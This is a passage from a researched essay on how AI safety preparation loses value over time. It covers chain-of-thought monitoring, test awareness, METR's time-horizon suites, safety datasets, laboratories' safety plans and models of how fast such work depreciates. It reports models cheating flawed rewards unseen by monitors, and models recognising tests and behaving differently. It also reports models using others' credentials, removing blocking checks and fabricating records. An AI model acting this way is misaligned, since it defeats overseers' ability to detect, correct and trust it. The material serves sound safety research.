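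Xie and colleagues think the middle of the reply matters more than the opening, whereas Wang and colleagues found that a word settled early has the most influence when it is near the beginning. Xie and colleagues also found that diffusion models tend to fill in their replies roughly from left to right even though they don't have to, so they differ less from older models in practice than in theory.

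Comparing numbers across papers is not a reliable way to rank the remedies. Jeung and colleagues reported that one attack succeeded on LLaDA 83 per cent of the time, while Wang and colleagues reported 40.5 per cent for the same attack, model and set of requests, probably because the two teams generated and judged the replies differently. Each team also tested its own defence. Still, the older approach left a large gap, and all three teams narrowed it.

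### Reading the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring became useful because training methods changed. Earlier language models could write out their reasoning when asked, but developers trained that text like any other output, which pushed it to look harmless. When developers train reasoning models on checkable problems, they reward only the result, so the reasoning can contain things the models have learned not to show in their answers. Korbak and colleagues mention monitors finding phrases such as "Let's hack" in this reasoning.

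They give two reasons to expect useful reasoning to appear in the text. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. Second, while a transformer works on one word, information passes only upwards through its layers. To do further work on a result from a late layer, the model has to write the result down as a word and read it back in. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text, and people can usually follow it because the model learned from human writing. The most serious kinds of misbehaviour probably require planning, which a monitor would have a chance to see.

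The position paper has 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides latent reasoning and rewards for reasoning that looks good, it names two less obvious threats. The first is that as laboratories do more reinforcement learning on checkable results, human writing has less influence on the final model, and the model's reasoning may drift away from readable English. The second is indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to write pleasing answers may change the reasoning too. Finding cheats in the reasoning and fixing the tasks that allowed them could also, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning does not reveal their cheating.

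Researchers published evidence on these threats in 2026. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested the effect of flawed rewards, which developers can hardly avoid because the reward for a complicated task rarely measures exactly what they want. They trained three open models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward favoured answers that broke it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs, and the flawed reward went to those that passed only some of the tests.

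The models trained on flawed rewards cheated in 87 per cent of their answers on average, against 5 per cent for the others. A monitoring model that read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18 per cent of the cheating. A model might reason at length about staying within the word limit and then write three times the limit. Yan and Hewitt had put no pressure on the reasoning itself. They explain the mismatch by saying that a model mostly reasons about what its prompt asks for, even while training teaches it to do something else.

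Counting the words would have exposed that cheat, and real flaws in rewards are usually less blatant than a reward for disobeying the prompt. The result matters more for misbehaviour that is hard to recognise from the answer alone. Yan and Hewitt also found a partial fix that does not require knowing the flaw beforehand. Another model examines answers that earned high and low rewards during training and describes what the reward seems to favour. They add this description to the prompt and train again, and the trained model then refers to it openly in its reasoning ("We need to produce buggy solution"). Their two measures of how well a monitor can detect the problem rose by 24 and 42 points on a 100-point scale.

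Reasoning that never becomes text is the more drastic case. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that write out their reasoning, models that answer directly, and two kinds of model that reason in a short series of internal states. All had about a billion parameters. They tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had relied on a hint, such as a user mentioning what they thought the answer was. To establish whether the model had in fact relied on the hint, they ran it with and without the hint and checked whether its answer changed.

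A probe on the model's activity as it gave its answer was the most consistent monitor, and it worked for both latent and written reasoning. In mathematics, a monitor that read written reasoning did about as well, because the steps often failed to lead to the answer. The text revealed less on general-knowledge questions, where many lines of reasoning fit the same answer. Ferreira and colleagues also translated the latent states back into words and trained a monitor on that text, which closed the gap in mathematics but not on the general-knowledge questions. On questions from a different source, detection held up in mathematics but weakened elsewhere. They conclude that the task and the access to a model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

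This result is more reassuring than the position paper, but the evidence is narrow. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and Ferreira and colleagues had to train them further to make them rely on hints often enough to study. That extra training may have made the habit easier to detect. Choosing a hinted answer also needs little planning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe could detect a plan that a large model had worked out over thousands of latent steps.

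### The first reported declines

In September 2026 OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and that the range of tasks it can do without any chain of thought is "greatly expanded" (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). The expanded range weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to think in text. Press reports suggested that Astra has a looped design, in which information passes through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a word. This would allow more reasoning between words, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the design.

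Davies and Bearman say that Anthropic raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its own most powerful models, beginning with the system card for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still considered the model's reasoning legible and informative.

About two years passed between the technique's first use and its first reported decline, counting from o1 in September 2024 to Astra, or 21 months if the count ends at Anthropic's June card. Korbak and colleagues recommended investing in the method only in 2025, so anyone who took their advice had little more than a year before a decline was reported. The technique can still be useful despite the decline. OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running.

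Davies and Bearman, working through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want developers to report such declines in a regular form. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with something to report:

1. The model needs written reasoning for hard tasks. Developers should give qualified outsiders access to the reasoning and to details of the architecture.
2. People can read the reasoning, which developers can score for legibility.
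3. It reflects what the model actually computed, which tests of faithfulness can check.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour. The figure to report is the share that gets past it.
5. Reading the reasoning catches more than watching the model's actions alone, and developers should report how much more.

If several of these get worse together, the earliest broken link shows where monitoring first failed. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish. None of them reports every item on the list, but each item has been reported by at least one, so the list is probably feasible. However, most of the figures come from the developers' own private tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

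The framework needed revising within months. The first version, in July 2026, measured readability by the share of the reasoning that counted as human language. The November version used the legibility score instead, and added the request for architectural details because a model's written reasoning may no longer capture all of its thinking. Davies and Bearman had hoped that publicity would make developers reluctant to let monitoring decline, but they concede that OpenAI released Astra despite heavy criticism.

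### What it cost to adapt

None of the papers reports how many hours its experiments took. The number of authors and the materials needed together give a rough idea of the effort, though the number of authors is a crude measure because some contribute little and others work on several papers at once.

| Technique | New kind of model | Authors | Materials | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, tuned lens, probes | Mamba, RWKV | 3 | Existing datasets; lightly edited code for the lens and probes | None needed |
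| Circuit analysis | Mamba | 2 | One small open model | A way to block both routes between words |
| Refusal in the middle of a reply | LLaDA | 3 | 3,000 existing questions; 12 minutes on two graphics processors | Different target words |
| Refusal at any position (A2D) | LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream | 7 | 30,000 existing examples | A marker replaces harmful text |
| Keeping early refusals | LLaDA, Dream | 4 | No training | A rule for choosing words |
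| Monitoring of reasoning | Latent-reasoning models | 3 | Labelled examples of the behaviour | Probes replace reading |

The original techniques took more resources to develop, though an exact ratio can't be calculated. OpenAI needed hired contractors and tens of thousands of prompts to train InstructGPT. That training taught the model to follow instructions in general, and the diffusion models had already been through their own version of it before anyone added the new defences. The later teams mostly saved the work of finding out what to try and how to test it. They could reuse collections of harmful questions and standard attacks that others had prepared for left-to-right models, and they knew from earlier research that safety training tends to affect mainly the opening words of a response.

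Belrose had co-written the original papers on the tuned lens and the Alice and Bob experiments before moving both to Mamba. A team without that experience would probably have taken longer, and the number of authors doesn't reflect this difference.

The adaptations came quickly. Mamba appeared in 2023 and the first transfer studies in 2024. LLaDA and the first two defences designed for it appeared in 2025. A delay of up to a year hardly matters to someone preparing a decade ahead, but it could take up most of crunch time if a new architecture arrived just before transformative AI.

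These cases are probably easier than a typical paradigm shift. Mamba and LLaDA learn from the same human text as transformers and do much the same job, whereas the move from game-playing agents to language models changed the task, the data and the training all at once. There are also few papers about techniques that failed to transfer. The evidence supports only the claim that when developers change just the architecture, a few people can usually get a technique working again within months.

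Monitoring a model's reasoning is the exception. Ferreira and colleagues recovered much of the signal, but they did so by switching to probes, which need access to the model's internals and examples of the behaviour they are supposed to find. By contrast, someone reading a chain of thought can come across misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

All of the transfer studies also depended on open models. Paulo and colleagues chose Mamba and RWKV partly because strong versions were free to download, and the work on diffusion models relied on the open models LLaDA and Dream. Nobody outside OpenAI can run such studies on Astra, or even confirm how it is built. If the next architecture first appears inside a closed laboratory, the people best placed to adapt safety techniques to it may have to wait for access.

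## How quickly datasets, tests and written plans date

A small team can usually get a technique working on a new kind of model within months. Datasets and tests are harder to adapt because most of their value lies in particular questions and tasks, which models can outgrow even if the architecture stays the same. Written plans depend on both the technology and the organisations behind them, so a plan can end even if all its assumptions about AI still hold.

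### Two datasets

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its 817 questions, which some people would get wrong, cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned more of the falsehoods in their training text. Lin and colleagues suggested that further training with some aim other than imitating web text would improve truthfulness more than making models larger.

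OpenAI soon did something similar with InstructGPT. The finding that larger models are less truthful applied to models trained only to imitate text, and laboratories were starting to treat imitation as just the first stage of training.

The questions have no clear end date. Because they are public, later models may have been pretrained on both the questions and the answers. The questions also leave little room to distinguish strong models. A model that matched people would miss only 49 questions, so a few disputable answers could decide which of two such models ranked higher.

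Anthropic described its preference data in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) made about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons by asking a model for help and picking the more helpful of two replies. They also made about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, in which they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply.

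Anthropic's researchers themselves pointed out a flaw in this design. Each conversation continued from the reply a worker picked, so the helpful conversations tended to improve and the harmful ones to get worse. The researchers believed this made it difficult to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers pick the better reply in both cases.

Eight months after releasing its dataset of human comparisons, Anthropic trained a harmless assistant in *Constitutional AI* (2022) without any human labels for harmlessness, though it still used human comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic no longer needed the harmlessness half of the dataset for its original purpose, but other researchers kept using it. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used the harmlessness comparisons to train a reward model nearly two years after their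 release, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited the whole dataset. How long a dataset stays useful therefore depends on who is using it, since an old one can be a convenient standard for comparing training methods long after its makers have found a better way to do the job.

### METR's suite of tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it mostly hires skilled people to do each task and records how long they take, then runs each model on every task six times. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. In a simple form, this is

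p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Suppose b is 1 and the hardest tasks in a suite are 31 that take eight hours each. A model with a 32-hour horizon would complete about 25 of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 28. Luck, or a few badly designed tasks, could easily produce a difference of three.

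METR published its first suite in March 2025, with 170 tasks, of which 14 would take a person eight hours or more. By the end of the year, that was too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.5 precisely. METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes, but the top of the confidence interval was over 21 hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a second version with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. The number of long tasks rose to 31, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

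The new version narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between about 3 and 12 hours. It also cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4, a model from 2023, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The model hadn't changed, so the difference came mostly from the choice of tasks. METR already warned that few tasks remained that the newest models couldn't do.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February and revised the estimate in March, when it corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but affected earlier ones less (METR, 2026). As models approach the top of a suite, the result depends more on such choices in the analysis. After the correction, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved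 some of the hardest tasks in the suite. On 8 May, just over three months after the second version came out, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's own trend implied something close to this. If horizons double every T days, and the suite can measure up to a length L, it will take

T × log₂(L/h)

days for the leading model's horizon to grow from h to L. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days and the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Getting from there to 16 hours takes 1.6 doublings, or about 140 days. By the same formula, making the longest tasks eight times as long would buy only three doublings, which is about nine months. The cost keeps rising meanwhile, because somebody has to design tasks that take weeks and pay people to complete them.

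*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger update that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that no program can score. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

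Tasks like these leave more room to measure improvement, but they need expert judges. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. They are also closer to what people want to know, since OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite.

METR has also tried a measure that isn't limited by the length of the longest task in a test set. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each one per cent increase in speed, including the cost of failed ideas. The six AI models METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The expenditure horizon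 can keep rising, but volunteers keep improving the contest record, so models tested at different times may face problems of different difficulty.

### Tests that models recognise

A safety test can become misleading even when models score far below the maximum, because a model may notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that in 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to measure how well they could tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Some models recognised typical formatting or synthetic web pages, and the best ones named particular public benchmarks. All of them guessed "test"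 too often, so part of their success at spotting tests came from a general tendency to give that answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, said it was being tested, or refused to continue, in about 13 per cent of cases. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Its good behaviour in tests had therefore depended partly on recognising them. Even with the patterns suppressed, however, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

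That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, also reported on training OpenAI's o3 against scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers don't want. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference whose figures need checking against the original, the training reduced scheming but raised o3's rate of test awareness from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. If the figures are right, some of the apparent improvement may have come from o3 getting better at spotting tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who work at Apollo and OpenAI, wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

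OpenAI's latest figures are much higher, though its tests and counting method differ from Anthropic's and Apollo's. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, but they did so in only 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

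All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen think the gap depends on what a model believed the test was for. Models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. Researchers therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested just by assuming that it behaves worse outside the test. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the study covered only six models.

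OpenAI says each generation of its models detects tests more easily, so a scenario that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Such a scenario may last only as long as a model generation, which in 2026 meant a few months. Simulations that OpenAI builds from real conversations have the same weakness, since a model can notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies. OpenAI still uses fixed tests to compare models and spot regressions. It also monitors how models behave in training and in use, and has AI auditors search for failures. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records.

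Anthropic reported similar doubts in its 2026 Risk Report. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Most of the percentages above count only cases where a model writes that it is in a test. Developers already report that the chain of thought is becoming less informative, so these counts could fall even as models get better at recognising tests.

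### Three written plans

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that aimed to solve the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. It expected the team's research priorities to "evolve substantially", and promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

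The team lasted until May 2024, about ten months into its planned four years. That month Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen sources who said the team had never received anything close to the promised compute. It got a much smaller share of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One source said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent, so it could have meant a fifth of the compute every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year.

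The promise would also have lost value on its own, because OpenAI had tied it to the compute it had in July 2023. If the company's compute had since grown fourfold, 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25 per cent of the new total. The automated researcher was still a reasonable bet, judging by Anthropic's 2026 experiments with such agents. OpenAI ended the team for organisational reasons, before anyone could show whether the team's technical approach would work within the four years.

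Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, lasted longer. It was based on the assumptions that people could measure when a model reached a dangerous level of capability and that safeguards for that level could be ready in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company kept this commitment through three revisions and dropped it in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, 29 months after the first version.

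According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The blog thezvi, which follows the laboratories closely, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken commitment. Some of them concluded that laboratories' safety commitments were worth nothing. But much of the policy's content survived in later versions and elsewhere. GovAI says that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

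The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions. Four appeared in the 29 months before version 3.0, and then five, including 3.0, in less than five months of 2026. Technical change may have contributed to these revisions, and it is starting to make the new policy out of date too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR on METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. From her reading of the investigation's report and the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

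Of the written plans, Google DeepMind's from April 2025 states most clearly what would make it obsolete. Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm, which they define broadly as scaled-up learning and search, will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. This assumption would be wrong if progress stalled or a new paradigm replaced the current one.

They give three reasons not to expect a stall before 2030: more compute, more data and better algorithms have driven most past progress, these inputs can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates, and that growth should keep producing gains. For compute, they rely on a study of four possible limits: electricity, chips, data, and the time signals take to pass through a network. The study concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. At fourfold growth a year,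 reaching that size takes a little under seven years.

They also give three reasons not to expect a replacement. The current paradigm has a large head start in expertise and money, investors have less reason to fund alternatives while it keeps producing results, and no alternative looks nearly as promising. But these reasons aren't independent. If investors put little money into alternatives, they will look immature partly for that reason, so their immaturity is only weak evidence that they couldn't catch up.

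By December 2026, the assumption that the current paradigm would continue had held for 20 months. It is easy to satisfy, because the paradigm is defined so broadly that even the looped design attributed to GPT-6 Astra would fit. But chain-of-thought monitoring has declined within the paradigm, so a developer who checks only whether the paradigm still holds could miss the loss of a safeguard.

### What ended each of them

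OpenAI ended its Superalignment team in a decision about staff and compute, and Anthropic blamed competition and a lack of regulation for dropping its commitment to pause. Neither company abandoned its commitment because AI had changed form, so these cases are not evidence of how often paradigm shifts make preparation useless.

When a patient leaves a medical trial after ten months for unrelated reasons, researchers record that the patient survived for at least ten months, and don't count a death. By the same logic, the Superalignment plan, which ended for organisational reasons, lasted at least ten months against technical change, and nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted. Someone estimating a yearly loss from technical change should treat it that way. Someone deciding whether to rely on a company's plan at crunch time should also count organisational endings, because an abandoned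 plan gives no protection.

The datasets and tests went out of date mostly because of technical change, though not because of new architectures. METR's suites stopped being useful because models became more capable, and scenarios become recognisable for the same reason. Anthropic replaced its harmlessness labels because it had found a method that needed less human work. If these cases are typical, tests of what models can do should go out of date much faster than techniques, even in a decade without a paradigm shift.

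The table gives lifetimes in months. It is a small, hand-picked sample of well-known cases, too few and too different to average.

| Item | Start | End | Months | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA questions | September 2021 | No clear date | Unknown | Not established |
| Anthropic's harmlessness labels, in its own training | April 2022 | December 2022 | 8 | A method using AI feedback |
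| The same labels, in outside research | April 2022 | Still in use in March 2024 | At least 23 | Nothing by then |
| METR's first suite | March 2025 | January 2026 | 10 | More capable models |
| METR's second suite, above 16 hours | January 2026 | May 2026 | 3 | More capable models |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 of a planned 48 | The company's decision |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 | Competition and lack of regulation, according to Anthropic |
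| Google DeepMind's paradigm assumption | April 2025 | Still standing in December 2026 | At least 20 | Nothing so far |

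## How fast preparation loses value, and when to do it

Nobody has measured how much value alignment preparation loses each year. Recorded lifetimes range from a few months, for the upper end of METR's second suite, to nine years so far, for the method behind RLHF. Anyone deciding when to spend money or years of work still needs an estimate, and a few people have written theirs down.

### Guesses and one measurement

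If usefulness falls at a steady rate d, the share left after t years is

e^(−dt),

and the half-life is 0.693/d years. A rate of 0.03 means a loss of about 3 per cent a year and a half-life of 23 years. At high rates the loss over a full year is slightly smaller than the rate, so 0.25 means losing 22 per cent.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can.) They calculated a yearly loss of 3 to 12 per cent by dividing the logarithm of each figure by 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away. Dividing by 28 gives 4 to 16 per cent a year, or a half-life of 4 to 16 years.

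Their model nevertheless assumes that research loses 3 per cent of its value a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 20. At that rate, 43 per cent of the research of 2022 would still be useful in 2050, which is more than the top of the range they guessed. There are reasons to use a low rate. Their guess covered only research on language models, and their stock of research also includes skilled researchers, who can move to new problems. They don't say how much either reason matters. The inputs are Cook's estimates, and he admits that he thought about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer.

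He expected other kinds of preparation to lose value much faster. He put the rate for influence over AI developers at 25 per cent a year, a half-life of 2.8 years, because a laboratory that listens today may not be the one that builds AGI. For direct work, such as putting safety measures into current systems, he used 50 per cent a year. Compounded continuously, that leaves 61 per cent of the value after one year and 37 per cent after two, though the paper appears to give 37 per cent as the one-year figure.

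In 2014 Ord guessed that early research might have less than a tenth of its later value, but he gave no yearly rate. A fall to a tenth over the 25 to 35 years he was planning for works out to a loss of 7 to 9 per cent a year, or a half-life of about 7.5 to 10.5 years. Changes in AI explain only part of that decline. If they account for a quarter of it, they reduce the value of early research by about 2 per cent a year.

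*Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2020) estimates how quickly companies' research and development loses value in major American high-tech industries, using government data from 1987 to 2007. The rates varied by industry and were generally above the 15 per cent a year that economists had traditionally assumed, which means half-lives of less than five years. The estimates rely on a model of profits, though, and a company's profit from an invention also falls when rivals copy it. A safety technique is at least as useful after rivals copy it. The business rates are therefore probably too high for alignment preparation, even if AI changes as fast as the industries in the study.

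Older safety ideas allow a rough check on these guesses. None of the five remedies for side effects that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 has become a standard part of training. Suppose all five were useful at first and each had an independent probability e^(−10d) of surviving ten years, where d is the yearly rate of loss. The chance that none would survive is about 0.1 per cent if d is 3 per cent, 5 per cent if d is 8 per cent, and 18 per cent if d is 12.5 per cent. This is only weak evidence against the lowest guesses, because the remedies were untested and some were flawed from the start.

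### Loss that comes in jumps

Most techniques do not lose a little usefulness every year. They keep working until developers change how they build AI, then lose a lot at once. Suppose paradigm shifts arrive at random, on average s of them a year, and each leaves a fraction k of a technique's usefulness. After n shifts the share left is k^n. The chance of exactly n shifts in T years is

e^(−sT) · (sT)^n / n!.

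Multiplying each share by its chance and adding them all up gives the expected share left after T years:

exp(−s(1 − k)T).

On average, jumps have the same effect as a steady loss of d = s(1 − k). With one shift every four years (s = 0.25) and half the usefulness surviving each one (k = 0.5), d is 0.125, or 12.5 per cent a year. The expected share of usefulness left is 69 per cent after three years and 29 per cent after ten.

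Few techniques end up near the average. After three years, there is a 47 per cent chance that no shift has happened and the technique keeps its full value, a 35 per cent chance of one shift, which leaves half its value, and an 18 per cent chance of two or more, which leave a quarter or less. After ten years, the chance of no shift is only 8 per cent, and the chance of at least two is 71 per cent.

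The value of k depends on the technique. A behavioural test that needs only a system that answers messages might keep nine-tenths of its usefulness through a typical shift, while a monitor that reads written reasoning might keep a tenth. After ten years at the same rate of shifts, the test would have an expected 78 per cent of its usefulness left and the monitor 11 per cent. Techniques that a small team can repair within months, like steering on recurrent models, belong near the top of the range, as long as the effort of repairing them is also counted.

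The value of s is harder to estimate. Counting by architecture and training method, there have been about two shifts in ten years, which is too few to give a precise rate. If the count is two, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from one shift in 40 years to seven in ten years. The 12.5 per cent used below is therefore an illustration, although it falls within the range implied by spreading Cook and Corlouer's guess over 28 years.

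Funding several techniques protects against sudden losses of value only if the techniques rely on different features, because techniques that rely on the same feature lose it in the same year. The average share of value left is the same either way.

### If the date were known

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget and knows that transformative AI will arrive in exactly ten years. Spending x in a year produces x^n of useful work, where n is less than 1 because the best projects get money first. With n = 0.5, doubling the spending produces 1.41 times as much work. Work done t years before the deadline keeps e^(−dt) of its usefulness. The funder does best when the last pound spent in each year yields the same amount of surviving work, so that

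n · x^(n−1) · e^(−dt)

is the same for every t. Solving for x, spending t years ahead should be proportional to

exp(−dt / (1 − n)).

The table gives the share of the budget that should go into the last three of the ten years. If preparation didn't lose value, that share would be 30 per cent.

| Yearly loss | n = 0.3 | n = 0.5 | n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% | 37% | 62% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 57% | 98% |
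| 25% | 68% | 78% | over 99% |

With a loss of 12.5 per cent and n = 0.5, the last three years get 57 per cent of the budget and the first three get 10 per cent. The loss matters most when returns hardly diminish, because the funder can then leave nearly all the spending to the end without much reduction in returns.

Getting the schedule exactly right matters less than these shares suggest. In the same case, the best schedule produces only about 6 per cent more surviving work than spending the same amount every year. A funder who waits seven years and then spreads the whole budget over the last three ends up with 20 per cent less surviving work than one who spends evenly. Waiting keeps the work from going out of date, but it concentrates so much spending in a short period that a lot of it goes to poor projects.

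The formula leaves out serial depth, which is a reason to start earlier. The hypothetical six-step programme for a deception test needs at least four years, so it cannot be finished if funding arrives three years before the deadline. But if shifts come every four years on average, a four-year programme has a 37 per cent chance of finishing before one occurs. Otherwise the team has to repeat some steps on the new kind of system, which may add several years to the minimum.

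It also leaves out growth, which can favour spending earlier or later. Unspent money can earn interest, which has the same effect as a higher rate of loss. At 5 per cent a year, the exponent becomes −(d + 0.05)t / (1 − n), and the share for the last three years rises from 57 to 67 per cent. Work that brings in more people, however, gains value with time. If the labour an early recruiter brings in grows by 20 per cent a year while its direction goes out of date at 12.5 per cent, the exponent changes sign and recruiting should come first. The same funder can therefore have good reasons to recruit now and put off training safeguards for particular models.

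### If the date is unknown

The funder actually has no date. The simplest assumption is that transformative AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, however long it has already taken, so that the average wait is 1/h years. The chance that it arrives around year t falls as e^(−ht), and work done today keeps e^(−dt) of its usefulness until then. Adding up over all possible years gives the expected share that survives to arrival:

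h / (h + d).

With d = 0.125, that is 62 per cent if the average wait is 5 years and 24 per cent if it is 25.

The second figure is surprisingly high, given that only 4 per cent of today's work would survive if AI were certain to arrive in exactly 25 years. Most of the difference comes from the chance that AI arrives early. With an average wait of 25 years, AI has a 33 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and those cases account for 81 per cent of the value that survives.

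This assumption also changes the advice about waiting. If the average wait for AI is 25 years, someone who puts off a piece of work for five years has an 18 per cent chance of being too late. If AI has not arrived by then, the work is worth as much as it would have been today, so the delay lowers its expected value by 18 per cent, whatever the yearly loss is. The yearly loss makes the work less valuable whenever it is done, so it is not a reason to wait. Waiting is better only if the amount of useful work that the saved resources can buy grows by more than h a year, which is 4 per cent in this example.

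The real situation will probably lie between these two cases, since AI capabilities give some sign of how close arrival is. The better the warning, the more a funder should save for the end, as in the case with a known date, while a funder who expects no warning should start now.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer combined most of these effects in one model. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence, meaning anything from personal contacts to laws. The model tracks three stocks:

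- Money earns interest and falls by whatever the funder spends. Its growth starts at 20 per cent a year, the recent rate for money in the effective-altruism movement, and slows to 8.5 per cent.
- Research grows with spending, with n = 0.3, and shrinks by 3 per cent a year.
- Influence grows with spending, with n = 0.2, and shrinks by 25 per cent a year. Having some makes it cheaper to get more, but competition makes it dearer. A dollar in 2022 bought about 60 per cent of the influence that it had bought in 2015, and they expect that figure to fall to 2 per cent.

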